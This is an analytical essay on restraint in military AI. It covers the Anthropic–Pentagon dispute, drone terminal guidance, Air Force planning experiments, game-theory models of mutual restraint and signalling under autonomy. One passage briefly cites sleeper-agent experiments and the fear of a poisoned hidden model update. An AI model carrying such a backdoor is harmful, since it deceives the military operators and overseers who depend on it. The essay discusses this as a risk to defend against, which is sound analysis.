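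A limit that only some suppliers insist on does little to restrain the state. Suppose four companies have good enough models, and each has an 80% chance of holding firm on a particular ban. If they decide independently, the chance that all four hold firm is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the Pentagon would probably find a willing seller. But the companies don't really decide independently. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation, which makes each of the others more likely to give way. There is also some pressure to hold firm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google.

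### Who should set the limits

Much of the government's case is about legitimacy, since voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not a company's chief executive. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The argument resembles Feaver's view that elected civilians have the right to be wrong. If a general may not overrule them even when he thinks his judgment is better, it is hard to see why a software company should be able to.

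But a company that declines a sale doesn't overrule anyone. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The legitimacy argument supports that freedom, but it is a much weaker reason to punish a company for its terms. It also doesn't support letting the defence secretary decide alone, because Congress is elected too and could write the two bans into law.

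The government also argues that a model with built-in limits is dangerous in combat. The D.C. Circuit's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). People could die if air-defence software declined to process a track with a missile 30 seconds away. This is a good reason to keep a model that refuses unpredictably out of such a role, but a weak argument against a contract term, which can't stop a model in the middle of a battle. Testers can also look for refusals before the model enters service.

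Hidden changes are harder to find, as the sleeper-agent experiments showed, so the fear of a poisoned update has some basis. But it applies to every supplier, and the Pentagon produced little evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to send one. The Pentagon's lawyers also told the court that the designation before Lin would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal summary. If the Pentagon had truly expected sabotage, it would surely have worried about that code.

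One argument for letting the supplier set limits is that Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it is well placed to judge whether the model can choose targets reliably. If it is right that Claude can't, the restriction also serves the army, which has little use for a weapon it can't trust. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

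However, Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it doesn't know what surrounding software, sensors or procedures might make a risky use safer. Its ban on autonomous warfare rests mainly on a technical judgment that better tests could overturn. Its ban on mass surveillance is partly technical, since Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but it also rests on a view about what the law should forbid. A company may refuse to sell on such grounds, but its expertise in machine learning gives it no special authority on that question.

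The bans were also narrow. They didn't prevent Claude from helping to sort intelligence in Maven, so even if every supplier had adopted them, most of the risks of decision-support systems would have remained.

### Competence and control

Kruck and Johansen (2025), in *The Competence-Control Tradeoff in Military AI Innovation*, analyse state control over private experts on autonomous weapons as a trade-off. A state that relies on private experts gains competence it lacks, but loses some control over the result. This is the principal-agent problem with a company as the agent. Tight control can reduce the competence the state gains if the best experts won't work on those terms.

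Hegseth wanted Claude's capabilities without Anthropic's conditions, and when he couldn't have both, he gave up the capabilities to keep control. It is hard to tell how much competence the Pentagon lost. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). But he had a strong incentive to say so, because Palantir is a Pentagon contractor and its platform had included Claude.

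The time the Pentagon took to switch is better evidence of its dependence. In early March it ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by about the start of September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 11 September officials were still planning to finish moving classified work by October. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and that the delay arose because Claude was built into several systems. Seven months is quick for a defence department, but if Anthropic had been able to cut off service overnight, the Pentagon would have had to replace it in the middle of a war.

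Suppose a headquarters is choosing between two models to handle 1,000 requests a day. The first refuses 10 requests and answers 95% of the rest correctly, which gives about 940 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. The second refuses nothing but is right only 90% of the time, which gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The first model looks clearly better, unless the 10 refusals fall on the most urgent requests. Staff also notice a refusal immediately, whereas they may never notice a wrong answer. Sending the 10 refused requests to the second model would raise the number of correct answers from about 940 to about 950.

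### Making models replaceable

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose building military systems so that this kind of substitution is routine. They worry that a supplier can shape military decisions through its usage restrictions, its updates and the threat of withdrawal, and that it can withhold the information officers need to work out why a model refused something. They also worry that staff may come to treat a favourite model's habits as the normal way to work.

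In one proposed design, commercial models do the analysis and the state owns the rest of the system. A model might propose that a building is a barracks, in a format that every approved model shares. The state's software would then check the proposal against its rules, perhaps including one on the age of the latest image, and send it to an officer. The software would also record the model's version, the request, the rules that applied and the officer's decision. No model could order a strike. The army would choose when to update a model and could go back to an older version. If a supplier withdrew, staff would connect another model and keep the same rules, approvals and records.

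Much of Wei and Shu's argument is sensible, though they offer no experimental evidence. Keeping a tested version in service directly addresses the fear of a poisoned update, and common records would make errors easier to investigate. CNAS's earlier advice to buy from at least two independent developers is in line with their argument.

Replacing a model is harder than the design suggests, because models fail in different ways. If the army set its threshold at 85% confidence for one model, the same figure from another model might mean something quite different. Testers would have to repeat their trials with the new model before the army could rely on it, and Hegseth has halved the staff of the Pentagon's testing office. Keeping an old version also conflicts with his demand to use the newest models within 30 days of release, and the old version would gradually fall behind newer ones.

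State-owned rules also don't remove the triage trap, because the software around the model can't check information that the model leaves out, such as the possibility that a barracks is now a school.

The larger difficulty is that making a model replaceable weakens the supplier's restraints on its use as well as the supplier's leverage. In the example with 1,000 requests, the second model fulfills whatever requests the first one refused. That is useful if the refusals were mistakes, but dangerous if they were the last obstacle to an unsafe strike. The state's own rules would then have to prevent the strike, but ownership doesn't make those rules strict, because the officials who can require a person's approval in software can also delete the requirement.

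Contracts could require each supplier to tell the army, the army's testers and the relevant committees in Congress where its model fails, and to update that account with every version. This would keep the supplier's knowledge available without giving it a veto. If Anthropic's tests showed that Claude couldn't reliably tell howitzers from harvesters, the army would have to address that evidence before using Claude for the task, and the warning would stay on file after the army stopped using Claude.

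## What restraint costs in speed, reach and numbers

An army that heeds every supplier's warning, waits for every approval and keeps each AI system to one task will do some things more slowly than a less careful rival and be unable to do others. The disadvantage is greatest when attacks are fast or numerous, the enemy jams radio links, a few people run many vehicles, or a problem draws on many kinds of information. It also depends on exactly what the rules require, and a small change to a rule can sometimes recover most of the lost capability.

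### Fast and massed attacks

A warship that detects a group of missiles 25 km away, closing at 300 metres per second, has about 83 seconds to respond. If an officer takes 10 seconds to approve each shot, the ship can fire at no more than eight missiles, and a ninth will get through however good the interceptors are. Software that needs no approval could keep firing until the ship ran out of interceptors.

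Aegis crews avoid most of this delay by using firing rules written in advance. A person still decides whether the ship is under attack, but the rules then determine which objects to shoot at. This occasionally leads to mistakes like the Phalanx burst that hit the Missouri.

Speed was also the reason for automating the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) recounts that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of the program's advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. Engineers would not know what the enemy's decoys looked like until the battle. A navy can practise with a ship's gun against target drones, but the missile shield could not be tested under realistic conditions. Other military software became reliable through repairs in the field,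 with programmers flying out to ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. The speed of such a war was a strong reason to remove people from the system, but there was little evidence that the software would work.

### Drones under jamming

Pilots steer most of Ukraine's small attack drones using video from an onboard camera. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, frontline operators say that cheap drones of this kind typically succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. The signal can also arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck hard to hit.

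Terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the truck on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone into it without a radio link. CSIS reports that this autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since the average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the success rate, which is about 8 at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

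These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, not from a controlled trial. Developers claim hit rates of 80%, but frontline commanders report mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarizes a report by the drone journalist David Hambling. One guidance module, the TFL-1, hit its target in all ten trial launches, but a brigade that then bought 100 of them reported success in about half of its first 20 combat uses (UAS Vision, *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*). Both samples are small, so ten hits out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and ten out of twenty with anything from about 28% to 72%. A hit doesn't always destroy the target, because the guidance can steer a drone to a tank but can't reliably pick out the tank's weakest point.

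Even so, at a 50% hit rate a unit needs two drones per hit instead of eight, and the module costs under $100. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), a pilot says that without the extra guidance his team "simply could not hit" what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away. The technology spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) credits it with largely solving the jamming problem.

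In these systems, a person still chooses the target. The TFL-1 carries on by itself if the link fails, but only after that choice, as Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn explain in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. Requiring a person to select every target would therefore give up almost none of the gain, while requiring that a person be able to call off the attack until impact would give up most of it wherever there is jamming.

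The second rule would protect against changes at the target after the pilot hands over control. If the drone locks on from 1 km away and flies at 100 km/h, it flies without the pilot for up to 36 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the truck. Ukraine also guides some drones through fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, so the pilot keeps control until impact. However, the drone has to trail the cable as it flies.

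There is little public data on how much more an army gains by letting drones choose their own targets. The jump from 15% to 75% comes from a different kind of machine, so it doesn't support the case for fully autonomous weapons.

### One operator, many vehicles

Suppose each of a brigade's drones finds an object every five minutes that needs a decision, and each decision takes an operator one minute. One operator working without a pause can handle five drones, so 50 drones need ten operators. If the drones decide for themselves, one person could launch all 50.

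This matters a great deal to a country short of soldiers. Horowitz and colleagues write that Ukraine built an estimated four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025, and CSIS says the Ukrainian military's central aim in using technology is to get its soldiers out of direct combat. Autonomous features have also cut training to between 30 minutes and a day, so a unit that insists on flying drones manually must wait for scarce skilled pilots.

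In early 2025, however, swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves were still limited to small experiments, so any account of what militaries lose by restraining them is mostly a forecast. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered every machine remotely.

The brigade can also keep a person involved with fewer operators. If the software dismisses four out of five objects as obviously irrelevant and sends only the fifth to the operator, each drone requires a decision every 25 minutes, and one operator can handle 25 drones. The operator still sees every proposed attack. The brigade will miss any howitzers that the software wrongly dismisses, but those errors don't kill civilians.

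### Planning against staff officers

The best public comparison of military software with staff officers comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams get about two weeks to build a planning tool. Officers and tools then work on the same simulated problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets. A follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

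| Experiment | Staff alone | With software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 2 (2025) | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 (2025) | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH (2026) | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time |

The MASH figures come from one officer's account, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. He gave it before the analysis of the data was finished.

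After DASH 2, Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as ignoring whether a sensor suited the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rates the software as accurate as the staff. Both can be true, since staff officers also write plans that don't work. But the software can produce bad plans in large numbers. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's solutions were 70% valid before a possible fix. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid, and no staff has time to read all 300.

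*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's account for the Air Force, gives the DASH 3 results as 97% for the software and 48% for the human staff. Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, was more cautious in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, put the staff under stress and given them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staff and software both received about 20 pages of background, which the staff often forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had carefully cleaned up that material for its software beforehand. The comparison also exaggerates the software's advantage because it sets the best of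 several tools against typical staff. None of the tools was ready for real use, and writing candidate plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out.

With those caveats, the experiment shows where narrow software would be at a disadvantage. A bomber's route affects which tankers, jammers and cyber operations it needs, and a program that covered only aircraft would miss most of these connections. Linking separate programs, as MASH did, may partly solve this. MASH used one program to suggest what to do about a target, one to match weapons or other capabilities to it, and one to add the supporting forces. An Air Force system passed data between them. Each program stayed fairly narrow, though the whole chain would still need testing.

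The DASH figures also allow a rough estimate of how much human approval slows planning. If the software takes one minute per plan, 97% of its plans are workable, and an officer then spends ten minutes checking each one, the headquarters gets about 5.3 workable plans an hour. Without the check, it would get 58. Staff working without the software, at 19 minutes per plan, would produce about 1.5 workable plans an hour. The check therefore cuts the software's output by more than 90%, but the headquarters still gets over three times as many workable plans as its staff could produce alone. The reduction makes no difference to a commander who can carry out only two or three plans an hour.

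### Where restraint costs little, or helps

Much military work is slow for reasons unrelated to software. If a crew needs six hours to arm a bomber and fly it to its target, a ten-minute check adds less than 3% to that time, and staff can often do the check while the ground crew loads the bombs.

Irreversible decisions justify longer delays. Suppose checking a list of targets lets one valid target in 20 escape and prevents one wrongful strike per 50 proposals. The check is worthwhile if a wrongful strike does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a valid strike does good (1/20 divided by 1/50). Most commanders would accept that the check is worthwhile for a building that might be a school, but the same calculation favors skipping it when a missile is about to hit the ship.

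Narrowing a model's task can even improve its performance. Drone models are easier to build and spread when they do one predictable task, such as guiding the final approach, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets because these run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when the Russians change their camouflage. The drones could not carry a general model anyway, so the army loses no usable ability by choosing a narrow one.

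Restraint can also lead armed forces to use a system they would otherwise avoid. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what armed forces do with advanced models. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes a "trust gap" in which people rate a technology below its real worth. Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available, and the delay probably hurt their army. Soldiers in a more recent survey preferred air support from a crewed aircraft to identical support from a drone. An early accident can widen the gap, as may have happened with the Patriot missile system in 2003.

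An approval step may narrow this gap by letting people work with a system before they have to rely on it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools because she could build on their plans, even those that were only "about 80% solutions". If the software had sent those plans straight to pilots, their shortcomings would have been a reason to switch it off.

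### The Pentagon's case for speed, and Lindsay's doubts

There is a good argument for Hegseth's judgment that moving too slowly is the larger risk. A state that holds back misses targets and loses soldiers it could have saved every day, while the harm from a flawed system may never come. Using a system also reveals faults that a review would miss. In DASH 2, developers found within weeks that one adjustment would have raised a tool's share of valid plans from 70% to over 90%. And an enemy has no reason to wait. Even at the lower combat rate, the Ukrainian figures show that cheap software can make a large difference.

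Still, the fault in DASH 2 was found in a simulation, so it killed nobody. This supports rapid experiments more than rapid fielding.

Jon Lindsay questions whether AI will deliver as much in war as the argument for speed assumes. Companies that use AI, he points out, have plentiful data, many similar cases to train on, and stable institutions such as courts and common standards. Wars are rare and unpredictable, their data is confused and incomplete, and the opponents obey no common authority and try to spoil each other's information. He adds that AI needs supporting infrastructure, as cars needed roads, garages and petrol stations. An army that adopts it will need data managers, standard procedures and engineers, and may find the resulting system too complex to run. He therefore expects AI to do best in the parts of military life that most resemble a well-run office. *Exploring the Implications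 of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites similar work by Lindsay and Avi Goldfarb, who see AI helping with organisation, planning and logistics but not replacing judgment in the confusion of battle.

If Lindsay is right, restraint sacrifices less capability than the experiments suggest, because some of that capability would have failed in war anyway. DASH 3 fits his account well. The best tool succeeded with a tidy set of documents that its developers had prepared in advance, which would not be available in a war. Lindsay would also predict a gap like the TFL-1's drop from ten hits in ten to about half in combat.

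Ukraine is the best evidence against Lindsay's argument. Its drones work under heavy jamming, and the fighting supplies their training data. Lindsay joked in 2023 that war at machine speed is always ten years away, which is no longer true of the last kilometre of a drone's flight. But the war has gone on for years, giving Ukraine time to build the institutions he thinks AI needs, including a military dataset on which companies can train their models and official standards for guidance modules. An army in the first week of a new war would not yet have data from that war. His argument therefore seems weakest for narrow tasks in long wars and strongest for broad planning software on the first day of a war.

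### Two states and a shared accident cost

Even a state that doubts the benefits may drop its restraints because it fears that a rival will. A simple model shows when. Two states start at 0. If one drops restraint alone, it gains 2 and the rival loses 2. If both drop it, these effects cancel. Each unrestrained state also causes accidents that cost both states *c*, for instance through a clash that neither wanted. One state's results are then:

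| | Rival keeps restraint | Rival drops restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep restraint | 0 | −2 − *c* |
| Drop restraint | 2 − *c* | −2*c* |

Dropping restraint, which moves a state from the upper row to the lower one, changes its result by 2 − *c* in either column, so the state gains only if *c* is below 2. At *c* = 1, each state gains 1 by dropping restraint whatever the other does, so both drop it and end at −2, when they could have had 0 by both keeping it. At *c* = 3, each would lose 1, so both keep restraint without any agreement.

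Both states would be better off with mutual restraint at any *c* above 0. When *c* is between 0 and 2, neither will hold back alone, so they need an agreement and some reason to believe that the other side is keeping it. Above 2, holding back is in each state's own interest, even without an agreement.

The threshold in this model always equals what a state gains by dropping a particular restraint, so it won't be 2 in every case. The gain is large if a state stops requiring a person to approve each shot against a missile salvo. It may be nearer 0.5 if a state stops requiring a person to choose the target before a drone locks on, and then even a modest risk of accidents would justify keeping the rule. States could therefore keep some restraints unilaterally while they argue about others.

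*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes a related argument about AI regulation in general, that states which scrap safeguards to get ahead gain only a brief lead, because AI spreads so fast, and share the added danger. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In the model, a short-lived lead means a gain below 2. Abiri's argument is less convincing for a state already at war. Ukraine's drones helped it retake 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, and an advantage that lasts three months can be worth a great deal to an army planning a spring offensive.

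The model also assumes that accidents hurt the two rivals, but many hurt other people. If the victims are mostly civilians in a third country and a government counts only a quarter of the harm, it treats a true *c* of 6 as 1.5 and drops restraint. Courts, voters and allies can make a government count more of the harm.

### What states know about *c*

Nobody has a good estimate of *c*. Lonergan says it is deeply uncertain how fast AI will develop and which military uses will work best. Most of *c* probably comes from rare disasters, which are the hardest part to measure. Suppose a disaster would do each state 100 units of harm on the model's scale. If an unrestrained rival brings a 1% chance of disaster, *c* is 1 and the model favours dropping restraint, but at 3%, *c* is 3 and the model favours keeping it. A hundred crises without a disaster would be unsurprising if the chance were 1%, and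 would still happen about one time in 20 if it were 3%. There have been far fewer than a hundred crises between states with such systems.

A state that is uncertain about *c* should use its average value rather than its most likely one. If the state estimates an 80% chance that *c* is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 7, the average is 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2, so the state should keep restraint even though *c* is probably 1.

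Rivals may also disagree about *c*. Suppose its true value is 2, but one state estimates 1.5 and the other 2.5. The first state drops restraint and ends at 0. The second keeps it and ends at −4, although the two estimates were equally far off. Dropping restraint would not have helped the second state, which would still have ended at −4. Its officials will struggle to explain this result to their legislature and may start to prefer lower estimates.

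Near misses could provide better evidence, but armed forces tend to keep them secret. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, became public only through a leak. Each state therefore learns mainly from its own accidents and knows least about its rival's, even though those could also hurt it.

### States that are sure they could retaliate

Horowitz applies a similar logic to nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, usually with missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. He argues that the more confident a state is in this ability, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A government with submarines safely at sea doesn't have to respond to a warning within minutes, so it gains little from software that speeds up its response. A government that fears losing its leaders and missiles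 in a single attack might find an automatic response attractive despite the danger of a false alarm. In the model, the first government might gain 0.5 by dropping restraint and the second 4, so at *c* = 2 only the second would drop it.

Senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016, the general in charge of American bombers said that he liked "the man in the loop" for nuclear missions. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more tempted by automation because they may see their nuclear forces as vulnerable.

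Russia doesn't easily fit the theory that states build risky nuclear systems when they lack confidence in their arsenals. It has a large arsenal, with missiles on both submarines and mobile launchers, yet in 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts would hand launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies on nuclear weapons because it considers itself weaker in conventional ones. That is plausible, but it adds a second cause. The first cause, lack of confidence, is also hard to test because outsiders can't observe it directly. If they infer it from a state's decision to build risky systems, no evidence could count against the theory. They would need a separate sign, such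 as how many submarines the state keeps at sea.

The type of government may matter as much. Autocrats often distrust their officers, and a machine can't refuse an order or join a coup. A dictator could therefore want fewer people involved in a launch even if his arsenal were perfectly safe. Horowitz raises this possibility himself, and it would weaken his claim in several of the countries that worry people most.

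AI could help an enemy follow mobile launchers with drones, or track submarines with sensors in narrow seas. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike possible, because the attacker would have to find every launcher at once and hit each one before it moved, and because tracking submarines depends on batteries and underwater communication as well as algorithms. But even before the technology justifies it, a government may lose confidence that its forces would survive an attack.

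Automation might even make a vulnerable state feel safer. Uncrewed submarines could stay at sea for months, and faster detection of a launch would give leaders more time to think. Whether the gain outweighs the added risk of accidents depends again on *c*. Some theorists hold that accidents are unavoidable in systems as complicated as nuclear forces, and that luck was the main reason the Cold War passed without an accidental nuclear war. Others credit careful planning and training. Horowitz acknowledges that it is too early to settle this with evidence.

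His claim covers only nuclear forces, and conventional forces may be the greater worry. The United States is about as confident of its second strike as any state, yet it is racing to put AI into the rest of its military. If conventional war speeds up enough, a government could fear losing before it can consider its nuclear options, and so adopt a quicker launch procedure. If conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communication links, a conventional attack on those systems could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

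## How restraint changes what an adversary can infer

An attack on a shared radar could start a nuclear war, depending partly on what the other side thinks the attacker intended. Governments can't observe each other's intentions, so they infer them from what the other side's forces do. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* recalls that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban Missile Crisis was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he couldn't learn by counting missiles.

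### Orders, errors and default settings

An act reveals a government's intentions only if the government chose it. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers took this as an escalation by Moscow, but Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission. Johnson (2023) writes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that leaders tend to see their adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are. He also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that decision-makers who already think another state is hostile will read ambiguous information as confirming that belief.

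AI adds new ways for an attack to happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose a patrol drone on a disputed border fires at the other side's outpost. A general may have ordered the attack, or the software may have mistaken a tractor for a missile launcher. Or the drone may have worked correctly and fired because a technician's setting from months earlier, still in place, was to fire at any radar that locked on to it. Soldiers in the outpost can't tell which of these happened.

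CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that an autonomous system can follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander would not have wanted. A soldier can interpret guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and disregard an order that no longer fits the situation, but a program applies its rules even in situations its author never imagined. A commander who sends an autonomous system into a crisis has therefore chosen some of its responses in advance, perhaps unknowingly.

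The drone's own government may not know what happened either until engineers have read the logs. If it then says the attack was a malfunction, the other side has to consider that a hostile government would say the same.

Restraint rules out some explanations for an attack. If the other side knows that an officer must approve every shot, it can rule out the forgotten setting, though the officer could still have been misled about the tractor. But it learns only that somebody decided to attack, and must still work out why. In a Department of Defense (2014) simulation of a war with China, the people playing the Chinese side ordered intercontinental missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The people playing the American side misread the move as a signal of resolve and sent their own ballistic missile submarines to sea.

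### What an incident should do to an observer's beliefs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much restraint can clarify. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a neighbouring state is hostile. A hostile neighbour causes a border incident in any given month with probability 0.6. A peaceful neighbour never orders one, but its machines cause one by accident with probability 0.3. After an incident, the probability that the neighbour is hostile is

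(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33.

If restraint cuts the accident probability to 0.05, the same incident is much stronger evidence:

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

After a month without an incident, the probability that the neighbour is hostile falls to 0.125 if it controls its machines loosely and to 0.095 if it restrains them, so a calm month is slightly more reassuring under restraint.

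That small gain depends on treating 0.6 as a hostile neighbour's total chance of causing an incident. If its machines also have accidents, on top of the attacks it orders, a calm month lowers the probability that it is hostile to 0.091 with or without restraint. An incident would still raise that probability to about 0.38 under loose control and 0.76 with restraint, so restraint helps mostly by making incidents stronger evidence of hostility.

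Whether this clarity prevents wars depends on how readily the observer retaliates. Suppose a patient observer retaliates only if it thinks hostility is more likely than not, while a nervous one retaliates at any probability above 0.25. The original example gives these chances for a single month:

| | Loose control | Restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient observer retaliates for an accident | 0% | 4% |
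| Patient observer lets a hostile attack pass | 12% | 0% |
| Nervous observer retaliates for an accident | 24% | 4% |
| Nervous observer lets a hostile attack pass | 0% | 0% |

Restraint helps greatly with a nervous observer because it prevents most of the accidents that would lead to retaliation. With a patient observer, it creates a new danger. Under loose control, a patient observer dismisses every incident as a probable accident, including real attacks. Under restraint, it responds to real attacks but also to the few accidents that still happen. A state that has made accidents rare therefore needs a quick and convincing way to explain one even more.

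Loose control also lets a hostile state order an attack and blame the software. Even if this excuse tempted a hostile neighbour to raise its chance of causing an incident from 0.6 to 0.9, an incident would raise the observer's probability that the neighbour is hostile only to 0.43. A second incident would not necessarily show that the neighbour is hostile, because copies of a program repeat each other's mistakes, and two attacks in two months may result from the same faulty setting.

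A state that can blame its attacks on malfunctions has a harder time making its intentions clear when it wants to. A warning shot works only if its target believes that someone ordered it, so a government whose drones often fire by mistake will struggle to give a convincing one.

The observer also has to know how often accidents happen. If the neighbour restrains its machines in secret, the observer will keep assuming an accident probability of 0.3 and learn no more from an incident than before. A false claim of restraint is more dangerous. After an incident, an observer who believed the claim would put the probability of hostility at 75% when it should be 33%, and incidents would be frequent. A state that lies about its restraint could therefore end up at war because of its own malfunction.

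### RAND's war game

RAND, an American research institute, published an early study of these problems in 2020. Its researchers ran a war game set in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of AI systems and uncrewed vehicles. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has described the game move by move.

China opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands to show their strength, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. RAND reports that players used such settings to signal resolve. China only watched the exercise.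 The setting may have conveyed little, because a ship with autonomous defences looks like any other ship until someone fires at it.

China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Nobody had died yet. Japan and the United States then decided that China had gone too far, and they sank a crewed submarine. China answered with a large missile attack that damaged their fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

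According to RAND, the risk of escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is physically present. It is lowest when people decide and machines fight, because people can hold back and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge. It is highest when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the wargame, China mostly used the more dangerous arrangement and controlled when the conflict escalated. Japan and the United States mostly kept to the safer one, but they spent much of the game reacting.

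The researchers also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but a single game can't establish them. RAND would have needed to run the same scenario with people making China's decisions, because human players might have confused each other too, as they did over the missiles in the Pentagon's simulation.

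### Lost drones and accidents blamed on AI

Later researchers have run such comparisons, starting from the puzzle of why Russia responded differently to two incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals respond to the shootdown of an American military aircraft. Some groups learned that the aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone, in an otherwise identical scenario. The games, and a survey experiment on military officers, supported what he calls "remote-controlled restraint", in which leaders retaliate less for the loss of a drone because it causes less anger and less need to weaken the enemy or protect the country's reputation. President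 Trump gave the same reason after Iran shot down a $130 million Navy drone in 2019, saying it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been in it.

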